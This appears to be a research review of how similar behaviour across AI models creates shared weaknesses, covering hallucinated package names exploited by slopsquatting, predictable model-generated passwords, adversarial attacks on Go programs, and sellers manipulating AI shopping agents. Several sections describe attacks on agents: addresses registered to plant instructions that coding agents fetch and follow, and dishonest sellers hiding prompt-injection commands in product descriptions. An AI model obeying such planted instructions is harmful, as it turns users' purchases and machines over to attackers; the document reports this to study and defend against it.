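*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten AI forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. This result is narrow because all ten were copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and they weren't predicting future events. They traded in a simulated market on which of two answers to a quiz question was true. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

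The figure of 1.4 comes from applying the effective-number formula to the correlation between errors, φ. Working backwards gives the correlation it implies:

10 / (1 + 9φ) = 1.4, so φ = (10/1.4 − 1) / 9 ≈ 0.68.

Begin and colleagues report two correlations close to this. The ten Llama copies had a correlation of 0.696, which makes them equivalent to 1.38 independent forecasters. In a separate test of four model families, copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.679, equivalent to about 1.41 independent forecasters. The market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy alone, which was right 70.2% of the time. Markets of up to 40 copies did no better.

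Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten such models would be equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. That is still clearly better than using ten copies of one model.

Begin and colleagues traced part of the similarity to preference tuning, a training stage that teaches a model to give the kind of answer that people or other models prefer. They compared models before and after this stage. For Tulu 3, an openly available model, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a version almost nine times as large. Preference tuning seems to make each model concentrate on a few answers, so copies that sample at random still tend to give the same one. The experiment used only two-option questions, mostly about misconceptions, so the exact numbers may not hold for other tasks.

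*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared probabilities that three models from different developers, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave for 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters.

The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models' judgement has in common. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who put every event close to 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would depend almost entirely on the outcomes, which are the same for both. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and this finding is more useful to a trader. If that bias carried over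 to a market, a trader could sell the models overpriced bets on "yes" without knowing which model was buying.

### Choices with no right answer

Many of an assistant's choices have no right answer that would lead different models to agree, such as which of two equally good kettles to buy. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied such choices with 16 LLMs and 301 people. They asked each participant to name, for example, any city, colour or flower. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, others had to match an unseen partner's answer, and a third group had to give a different answer from their partner's. People could earn a $1 bonus for succeeding. The LLMs' instructions mentioned a reward, but they received none.

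| Chance that two participants give the same answer | Any valid answer | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one LLM | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different LLMs | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Ballestero and colleagues distinguish "primary" monoculture, the similarity that appears without any incentive, from "strategic" monoculture, the adjustment participants make when matching matters. The LLMs showed both, and they were much better than people at matching but much worse at avoiding each other.

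These rates put a lower limit on how well an outsider can predict a copy. If a model gives its possible answers with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, two copies match with probability *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …, which is at most the largest *p*. In a contest like matching pennies, where being predictable is a serious handicap, a rival with a copy can run it many times and always bet on its most common answer. That rival would guess right at least 58% of the time on average when the model simply picks something, and at least 27% of the time when it tries to be different.

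Results varied widely between models. Copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93% of the time even when they were supposed to differ, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 did so only 11% of the time. Telling the models that their partner was an exact copy reduced matching by two percentage points. The wording of the basic task mattered more. In the main experiment, models were told to think thoroughly only when they had to match or differ. Adding this instruction to the basic task reduced matching from 57% to 45% among the 14 models still available. The main data were collected in November 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

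### Similar behaviour and shared flaws

All these studies average over questions that weren't designed to exploit the models, but an attacker can search for one input that works. Two assistants that usually choose different kettles might both ignore return fees, so the same trick would work on both. If two assistants agree on 99% of purchases, it might still be that only one obeys instructions hidden in a product page, so an attack using them would fail on the other.

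The rate at which all models fail at once is closer to what an attacker cares about. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 leading models, shows that if all the models in a group are wrong together on a fraction β of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. In Kohli's experiment, all nine models failed on 51 of 1,000 questions, so the limit would be 94.9%.

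Hostile inputs can also produce shared failures that ordinary questions don't reveal. In a separate stress test, Zinner gave models severely conflicting instructions, and joint failures became about 4.3 times as common. Zinner warns that this doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in real use, but an attacker can create them on purpose. To measure how often exploits transfer between models, a vendor therefore has to build exploits against one model and try them on the others.

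## Have attackers used what language models do predictably?

Researchers have shown several times that an outsider can predict what an AI system will do and exploit it, but clear cases of criminals doing so are rare. The closest thing to real abuse is malware that has turned up under a few of the software package names that language models invent. The evidence on predictable passwords and on Go programs comes from experiments.

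### Packages that don't exist

Programmers build much of their software from packages of code that other people have published. They install these from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish there, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. When an LLM writes code, it often names packages to install, and some of these don't exist. If an attacker publishes malware under such a name, people who follow the model's advice will install it.

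Security researchers call this "slopsquatting". *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (Nesbitt, 2025) traces the word to a conversation about registries' logs of failed requests. Those logs show which missing packages people try to install most often, and therefore which names an attacker would most want to register.

*Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large study of the problem. The team gave 16 models programming questions, some from the forum Stack Overflow and some written by an LLM. They then checked the package names the models recommended against the registries' lists. The full paper, *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), reports that the models produced 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for openly available models. The models invented 205,474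 different names.

A name that a model invents only once is useless to an attacker because no later user will see it. Spracklen and colleagues therefore took 500 questions that had produced invented names and asked each one ten more times. IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) reports that 43% of the names came back every time. In their own summary, the researchers say that about 60% came back at least once. Roughly two in five never came back, but an attacker can identify and discard those names by repeating the question, as the researchers did.

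In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Churilov checked the names against the live registries in November.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
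| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

These rates are close to those of the best commercial models in 2024. The main improvement is that DeepSeek V3.2, the one openly available model in the group, no longer does much worse than the others. GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest share in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions.

Earlier versions of the paper gave higher rates, from 4.62% to 6.10%. They used package lists from 2025, which lacked newer packages. They also counted some correct code as mistaken, because a package's name in the registry can differ from its name inside a program.

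### One name for five models

Invented names give a direct measure of how well an exploit transfers between models. Churilov compared the models' lists of invented names in pairs. On average, 21.9% of the names that appeared on either list appeared on both. If two lists are equally long, that means each model shares about 36% of its invented names with the other:

2 × 0.219 / (1 + 0.219) ≈ 0.36.

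If we use this overlap as the transfer rate *t*, the effective number of variants for five models is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.36), or about 2. The true overlap is probably higher, because each model answered each question only once, and a second attempt would have turned up more shared names.

An attacker would do better than this average by choosing which names to register. All five models invented the same 104 names (earlier versions of the paper said 127), so someone who owned one of these names could reach users of all five with a single package. These names are less than 5% of the 2,282 different names in the study, but they account for 42% of the times that a model mentioned an invented package (2,699 of 6,363). The names that models invent most often are more likely to be shared by all five, and they are also the ones an attacker wants.

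Churilov suggests two reasons why models from different companies produce the same wrong package name. Their training data may include the same tutorials, which call a package by an informal name, or the models may extend a naming convention to cases where it doesn't apply. Either way, if one company corrected its model, people who use the others would still be unprotected.

A registry can protect all its users by refusing to register a name. The PyPI security team told Churilov that PyPI's rules allowed registration of 41 of the Python names on an earlier version of the shared list. On npm, outsiders could register 12 of the 16 shared names.

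Having the model check that a package exists is less useful because, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, the check passes as soon as the attacker has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of coding models that run on a user's own computer, gives some idea of how often this might matter. A classifier flagged 179 of the 823 package names as likely inventions. Half of these did not exist on PyPI, and the rest had records that looked suspicious, though that doesn't prove they were malicious.

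### What people have registered

The first registration of this kind was a test by Bar Lanyado, a security researcher who put 2,500 programming questions to several models and noticed that one invented Python package name kept recurring. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name in early 2024. It had 30,000 downloads within three months, according to Willison in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. The Chinese company Alibaba had copied the faulty install command into the instructions for one of its public projects, according to Durnas in *What is Slopsquatting?*, so invented names can also reach people who never consulted a model.

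Durnas describes a second case, in which the name of a nonexistent package spread without anyone planning it. An LLM included the name in a set of 47 instruction files it wrote for coding agents. Other people copied the files, and the name reached 237 code repositories. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name in January 2026 before an attacker could. The package still drew a few downloads a day, which Durnas attributes to agents following the instructions.

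Evidence of criminal use is weaker. Koi Security's *PhantomRaven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies* describes 126 npm packages that one operator published from August 2025, with more than 86,000 installs in total. The packages contained hidden code that collected information about the user's computer. Koi argues that the operator chose names that models tend to invent, such as "unused-imports" instead of the genuine "eslint-plugin-unused-imports".

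The names alone can't establish this, because a person in a hurry might shorten a long name in the same way. In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, Misal and Raj (2026) found 88 more packages from the same operator. They also call the strategy slopsquatting, but they explain some of the names as a bet that developers would forget a prefix, a mistake developers can make without AI. The operator later contacted them and said the packages were meant to show companies that they were vulnerable. Misal and Raj had criticised the packages for collecting far more data than such a test needs, but noted that they didn't appear to have taken passwords or other secrets.

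A larger campaign in August 2026 was more clearly malicious. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* reports that the packages installed software for stealing data and controlling the victim's computer. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counted 846 of them. Despite its title, the OpenSourceMalware report says only that the names appear to be either AI inventions or random variations on real names, and it gives no examples of a model recommending them.

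Churilov's study avoids this problem by starting from names that models had produced. Within about six months, somebody registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%. One of those packages carried malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. Researchers also register such names to stop attackers from using them, so most of the 25 may be harmless.

Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public from 30 April to 7 November 2026, which made it possible to test whether attackers were looking for such lists. People registered 1.0% of the names on it, compared with 1.1% of the names that were never public. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, but registrations did not surge.

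The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the test. An attacker might be able to claim such a name again, which is a danger for anyone who installs packages on a model's advice. But the overlap doesn't show that the original attackers had consulted a model. Attackers were registering misspelt names long before LLMs wrote code, and 54 of the 104 names that all five models invented differ from a real package by a single character.

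None of these cases proves that a criminal took a name from a model's output and used it to infect someone. The small number of registrations may have an economic explanation, since each of the 104 shared names came up, on average, only once in about 7,700 answers. A single company's programmers might never see a particular name. But if models gave ten million coding answers a day to the same mix of questions, each name would come up about 1,300 times a day. The attack is worth attempting only because so many people ask the same few models.

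### Agents that fetch things for themselves

A programmer can look up an unfamiliar package name before installing the package, but an agent with permission to install software may install it without checking. Agents also fetch things other than packages.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, studied requests to download a software project or install a "skill", an add-on that gives an agent new instructions. People usually give a project's name without its owner, so the model has to supply the rest of the address. The models gave a wrong address in up to 85% of attempts for projects and up to 100% for skills, depending on the model and on what the user wanted. Different models often made up the same address.

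The team then registered some of these addresses and placed instructions there. They tested nine products, including the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The agents fetched and followed the planted instructions in 20% to 100% of trials, depending on the product and the type of instruction. Each figure comes from only 10 or 20 trials. The researchers warned the companies before publishing. They ran the attack on their own machines, so the results show that it can work but don't measure how often criminals use it.

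Any particular invented package name comes up rarely, which may have protected users. The experiment removes that obstacle, because thousands of people may ask for the same project in the week it becomes popular. If their agents all guess the same wrong owner, whoever holds that address will receive many of the requests.

### Passwords that look random

Models also repeat themselves when they should be unpredictable, such as when someone asks for a password. Engineers measure a password's strength in bits of entropy. A password with *b* bits is as hard to guess as one chosen at random from 2*ᵇ* equally likely passwords.

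For *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked several leading models for a password 50 times each, always in a new conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 different passwords, and one of them appeared 18 times. Judging from this sample, two users who made the same request would get the same password about one time in eight.

The passwords that language models generate look strong, with a mix of letters, digits and symbols, and one widely used strength checker rated an example at about 100 bits of entropy. A truly random 16-character password would have about 98 bits. Irregular estimated that Claude's passwords had about 27 bits, based on how often each character appeared in each position. At a billion guesses per second, an attacker could try 2²⁷ passwords in under a fifth of a second, but would need about ten trillion years to try 2⁹⁸.

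Even the 27-bit estimate overstates how safe the passwords are. It adds up the uncertainty at each position as though the characters were independent, but the model tends to repeat whole sequences. Entropy also describes the whole range of passwords, while an attacker tries the most likely ones first. If a website locked accounts after ten wrong guesses, an attacker would have about a 1 in 13 million chance of guessing a password chosen at random from 2²⁷ options. If the user had asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in the same words, the attacker's first guess alone would work about 36% of the time.

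Irregular could use a more direct method for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, because OpenAI lets customers see some of the probabilities from which the model picks each character. One 20-character password had about 20 bits of entropy, compared with more than 120 for a random one, so an attacker would need around a million guesses to find it. One of its characters had a 99.7% probability, given the characters before it.

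Random sampling does not solve the problem. Even at the highest temperature Claude allows, the setting at which it samples most freely, its most common password still appeared twice in ten attempts. An agent can reliably solve the problem by calling a program that draws on a proper source of randomness, but agents don't always do this. With Opus 4.6, the coding agent Claude Code usually used such a program when the tester asked it to "generate" a password, but made one up when the tester asked it to "suggest" one.

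This matters most when nobody knows the model chose a password. A coding agent may set one while installing a database, and the user may never look at it. Irregular searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for fragments typical of these passwords and found dozens of matches, including in test code and setup instructions. It did not document any break-in that relied on such passwords.

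Using different models offers little protection here, even though the samples from Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash have no passwords in common and the transfer rate therefore appears to be close to zero. An attacker who has stolen a database of scrambled passwords and can test guesses offline needs only about ten times as long to try the likely passwords of ten models as to try those of one. In the break-even model, the cost *C* of attacking another variant is so small that the vendor would need an enormous number of variants.

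### Beating a program that is better than any human

LLMs invent packages and passwords as a side effect of how they produce text. Experiments with the board game Go suggest that even systems built solely to beat opponents have weaknesses of this kind.

KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it did not play ordinary Go well. It led KataGo into positions where KataGo made serious blunders. The best-known version is the "cyclic" attack, which exploits KataGo's poor judgement of groups of stones that form a ring.

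The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts learned it too, and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. The adversary's many practice games therefore didn't have to be repeated for each new target or attacker.

The obvious response is to train KataGo on examples of the attack. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness remained in versions of KataGo that had received such training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

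- training on positions that people had constructed to illustrate the attack
- repeated rounds in which the adversary and the defender each trained against the other's latest version
- replacing KataGo's neural network with one of a different design

Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the cyclic attack. The defended programs seem to have learned to recognise particular examples of it without learning the general idea.

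A fix of this kind still makes old attacks useless and forces the attacker to run another round of training, which could be enough to deter someone with little to gain. But it gives less protection than an ordinary software patch, which usually removes the flaw. The failure of the new network design also suggests that vendors may not be able to protect users by building variants, a remedy discussed in a later section.

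There are good reasons to expect other AI systems to be at least as hard to defend as Go programs. As Tseng and colleagues note, Go has simple rules and a narrow setting, and its programs are extremely strong on average and train by playing against an opponent. A shopping assistant has to deal with all kinds of products and web pages. However, the researchers could play against KataGo as often as they liked, and a vendor that hosts its own assistant doesn't have to allow unlimited attempts. Language models do seem to have a similar problem, since texts that mislead one model often mislead others.

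### Probing, repetition and a place to wait

In all these cases, attackers can practise in private before they target a victim, and the practice can be cheap. Churilov estimates that searching for invented package names on the scale of the 2026 study would cost about $1,160. Registering a package is free, so an attacker who earned $2 from each victim would recover that sum after 580 infections. This calculation leaves out the cost of writing the malware and turning access into money, which may well be larger.

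Preparing for a model's behaviour helps an attacker only if the behaviour recurs, but how often it must recur depends on the attack. A package name that appears once in thousands of answers can still be worth registering if enough people ask. Someone guessing a password on a website gets only a few attempts, so they need one that the model returns often.

The attacker must also be in a position to exploit the behaviour when it recurs. The cases differ most in how hard this is, which may explain why invented packages have come closest to real abuse. An attacker who registers an invented package name can wait for models to direct users to it. Someone who knows the password a model generates most often still has to find an account that uses it, and a Go player has to play each game against the program.

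It also lets defenders protect users without fixing the models. If a registry reserves an invented name, the models can keep recommending it, and the user will get an error message instead of malware. This is much harder to do in an online shop, because the seller already owns the product page that the assistant will visit.

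## What can sellers extract from AI buyers that choose alike?

A seller writes the product page that an AI shopping assistant reads, and can lawfully reword it until the assistant picks the product more often. Experiments show that small wording changes can win the seller a large share of an assistant's purchases, or let the seller charge more without losing them. Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated shops. The main exception is a small market in which staff at one AI company exchanged real goods.

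### From scattered quirks to a common bias

Human shoppers differ in what sways them. Suppose a shop calls its kettle "professional grade". The phrase makes 200,000 of a million shoppers 10 percentage points more likely to buy it and 180,000 others 10 points less likely. The shop sells 20,000 more kettles to the first group and 18,000 fewer to the second, for a net gain of 2,000.

Now suppose all million shoppers use one assistant, and the phrase makes it 10 points more likely to choose the kettle. The shop gains 100,000 sales. The phrase sways the assistant no more than it swayed the people who liked it, but no other buyers offset the effect. If the phrase had put the assistant off, the shop could have found this out by testing its own copy of the assistant, then tried different words.

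Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, expect demand to become more uniform as people delegate their shopping, because LLMs tend to reproduce average patterns from their training data. They add that assistants could restore some variety by learning each user's tastes. The paper is theoretical and offers no new data, but according to the *2025 AI Agent Index*, nearly all the agents it covers rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

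Some human biases don't cancel out either. For example, people also tend to favour products at the top of a page. How much a seller can gain depends on how large the assistant's biases are and how easily the seller can discover them.

### Position, badges and wording

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured such biases in a mock online shop called ACES. An AI agent saw a page of eight products and had to buy one. The researchers shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and badges to isolate the effect of each. They mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

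A product's position strongly affected how often the agents chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. The best position varied between models. When the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product and Gemini favoured the third. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

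To compare these effects, the team fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product has a score *U* and the agent picks product *i* with probability

*e*^*Uᵢ* / (*e*^*U₁* + … + *e*^*U₈*).

For Claude Sonnet 4, the platform's "Overall Pick" badge raises a product's score by 1.060, and its price lowers the score by 1.623 × ln(price). A seller who gets the badge can therefore raise the price by about 92% without losing sales, because 1.623 × ln(1.92) ≈ 1.06. The table shows the price rise that would offset each of four advantages.

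| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving from the second row to the first | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| 0.1 more stars | about a third | 67% | about a quarter |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

A tenth of a star is a small difference in quality, so these figures give sellers a strong reason to buy or forge reviews.

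The agents also tended to concentrate their purchases on a few products and ignore others entirely. An update to the model could drastically change which products they favoured. A seller that has tuned its page to one version may therefore have to retune it for the next, and an honest seller can lose much of its business without changing anything.

Allouah and colleagues then tested what a seller could gain by rewriting its product description. They ran each buying agent 200 times to see which products it chose. They gave the results to a second AI model, which acted for one seller and rewrote that seller's description without inventing any features. Then they ran the buying agent 200 more times. The seller's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. If a million users of one assistant each bought a kettle,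 a 5.6-point gain would mean 56,000 extra sales for the seller.

The effect varied widely around the averages. In three quarters of the product-model combinations, the new description made no statistically significant difference. In the rest, the gains were often very large, including 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 for a phone cover with Gemini.

A larger market share for one seller doesn't necessarily hurt the buyer. If two mousepads are equally good and cost the same, the user loses nothing when the AI picks the one with the better description. How much users could lose depends on how much more they would pay for the one with the better description.

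### The price of a sentence

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much a seller gains from adding one sentence to a product description. They showed AI models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added the sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The total increase is the sentence's value to the seller. The audit took 113,472 trials and covered headphones and coffee machines.

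The table shows the results for headphones, as a percentage of the original price.

| Added sentence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 15.1 |
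| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 22.3 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 0.0 |

With GPT-4o, the claim about 10,000 customers was worth a price premium of about $17, or 13%, on a $130 pair of headphones. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with this claim every time. It also almost always chose a product whose description mentioned a printed serial number, but that sentence was worth a premium of only 2%. Market share alone may therefore not distinguish a sentence that does little more than break ties from one that makes the buyer pay much more.

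Some of these premiums may be reasonable. Popularity and expert advice are evidence of quality, if the claims are true, and a recommendation from "audio experts" had almost no effect on GPT-4o when the product was a coffee machine. The premium in the last row is harder to defend, because the competing product's sentence, "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", stated the same fact. GPT-4o would pay 22.3% more for the positive wording, although a seller could charge this premium only against a rival that used the negative wording.

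With some models, a seller could raise its price without changing anything else and still keep many of its orders. When two products were identical except that one cost 10% more, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet almost never chose the more expensive one, but GPT-4o mini did so 35% of the time and Amazon's Nova Micro 44% of the time.

Buecheler and colleagues also showed how easily a seller could search for good wording. They tested nine sentences on GPT-4o and kept the best. In fresh trials, its effect was 13.3 percentage points larger than the average of the nine. The exact figures are less reliable than the ranking, because they came from only six pairs of products in each category and changed by up to about eight points when the team reworded the task.

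### When the first offer wins

An assistant that requests offers from several sellers can also favour whoever answers first. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might have to find a restaurant with certain dishes and outdoor seating at the lowest price. It could search for restaurants, question their agents, receive offers and pay.

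Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time, without waiting for another. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors, but it still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%.

A customer loses nothing when its agent takes the first of three equally good offers, but sellers who learn of this habit can exploit it. Suppose each sale earns a seller $5. At the rates at which GPT-4.1 chose each seller, the first to reply would earn an average of $3 per request and the third would earn 67 cents. The third seller could cut its price, but an agent that has already paid someone else will never see the discount, so the seller would do better to buy faster computers. The fastest seller can raise its price to the most that the agent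 will accept without looking further. The experiment did not measure that limit.

Unlike the agents in ACES, the leading models showed almost no preference for businesses near the top of the search results. This may be because they used the results only to decide whom to contact, and then chose between the offers.

Bansal and colleagues also tested dishonest sellers. Some claimed false awards, invented happy customers or spread scare stories about rivals. Others hid commands to the agent in their descriptions, which is called prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and often sent all their payments to the dishonest seller after a prompt injection.

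### When the platform profits too

An online marketplace decides which products appear first and which get a badge. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated what happens if the marketplace also learns to profit from an AI assistant's biases. The simulation had one marketplace, six sellers of different quality and one AI buyer. The marketplace could rank products by quality, by what sellers paid for prominence, or by a mixture of the two. Sellers chose how much to pay and how heavily to embellish their descriptions. The marketplace and the sellers each learned by trial and error which choices earned them the most, without communicating.

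Affonso measured the buyer's benefit as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. This averaged 0.303 with honest ranking and plain descriptions. It fell by 27% when only the platform learned, but rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned, because the better sellers earned more per sale and could afford more embellishment. When both learned, it fell by 37.1%, to 0.191, because sellers of poor products could then buy the prominent positions, where embellishment works best.

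Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion". The platform and the sellers don't need an agreement because, unlike rival sellers trying to keep prices high, they have no reason to undercut each other. That makes the harm difficult to address under competition law, which usually targets coordination.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how Affonso designed the buyer, which was a formula, not an LLM. With all biases removed, it would choose the best product only about 6% more often than the worst, whereas listing a product first makes it about 3.7 times as likely to be chosen as listing it in the middle. A buyer that picked at random would get an average benefit of 0.135, less than this buyer gets even when everyone exploits it. The buyer does well under honest ranking mainly because it relies on the ranking. The simulation shows how a platform could exploit that reliance, but 37% is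 not an estimate of what real users would lose.

### Bargaining against a known opponent

When prices are negotiable, a seller can also exploit how an assistant haggles. In one trade in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a seller's agent asked $75 for a folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. If the buyer's agent always opened at $55 and met the seller halfway, a seller who knew this could ask $95 and get $75.

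Project Deal was a week-long market among 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then negotiated for them without further human involvement. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. All the agents in this market ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

Anthropic also ran three parallel versions whose deals nobody carried out. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model than Opus. Across all four versions, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average for the same item than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

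The participants didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set, though with so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If users' instructions do make little difference, a seller who has studied the model can predict how it will bargain for almost any user.

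The gap between Opus and Haiku shows the value of a stronger negotiator rather than the value of knowing an opponent's policy. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) comes closer to showing the value of that knowledge. It uses records of 13 LLMs playing simulated bargaining and trading games to work out how each model would do against each of the others. Two players, Alice and Bob, know these results and choose the models that will represent them. A regulator also knows the results and sets the rules of the game to make the outcome as fair as possible.

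In one example, Alice and Bob start with payoffs of 0.49 and 0.50. Alice then releases a new model that would give her an advantage under the existing rules, so the regulator changes them. Under the new rules, neither player wants to use the model, but Alice gets 0.52 and Bob gets 0.46. Alice gains only because everyone could predict what her model would do. This requires a regulator that adjusts the rules in this way, so it would not work in an ordinary shop.

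### Could a shared assistant be the better buyer?

A shared assistant also has advantages that no individual shopper has. A single fix protects every copy, the assistant can compare far more offers, and its vendor can learn from the losses of all its users.

More offers help customers only if their AI agent searches well. In Magentic Marketplace, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the system gave them the three most suitable businesses. When the agents had to search for themselves, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led the agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, and that the agents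 then accepted poor offers because those arrived first.

Users may not notice their losses, as in Project Deal, but a vendor can find a weakness without complaints by running the same tests on its assistant as Buecheler and colleagues did. It also has much more to gain from those tests than any single shopper would.

Changing an agent's instructions can correct some biases. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore position and prioritise price, the agents became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge, although some position bias remained. That instruction would poorly suit users who care more about quality.

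Newer models have improved unevenly. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a poster on the ACES project by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, reports tests of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, all from late 2025. Position still affected these models' choices, and sellers could gain significant market share by rewriting descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every dishonest seller in Magentic Marketplace but still took the first offer. Jev, a 2026 model that outputs the probability of each choice instead of text, ignored most of the sentences in the pricing audit, yet would pay 15.4% more for headphones with the strongest claim of popularity.

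Training may never remove that last weakness completely, because a buyer who knows little else about two products should prefer the more popular one. The vendor can instead have the assistant check claims of popularity against sales figures and reviews in a record that sellers can't edit. A seller would then have to win customers before it could profit from claiming to be popular.

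## Can a rival profit from knowing how a pricing algorithm will respond?

Many online stores let an algorithm set their prices. A competitor can learn how the algorithm responds by changing its own prices and watching what happens, then use that knowledge to earn more. In the best-documented case, shoppers seem to have paid most of the cost, not the stores whose algorithms the competitor had studied.

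### Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, is suing Amazon. The FTC's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that in the early 2010s Amazon began testing whether other stores' pricing algorithms followed its prices, and found that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price".

Amazon then built an algorithm, Project Nessie, to predict how likely the cheapest other stores were to follow a price rise on a given product. Amazon raised prices where those stores were most likely to follow, and kept the higher price once they had. The FTC alleges that Nessie added $363 million to Amazon's profits in 2015 and, by Amazon's own calculations, more than $1 billion from 2016 to 2018, although Amazon sold fewer items. In April 2018 alone, customers bought more than 8 million items at prices Nessie had set, for almost $194 million.

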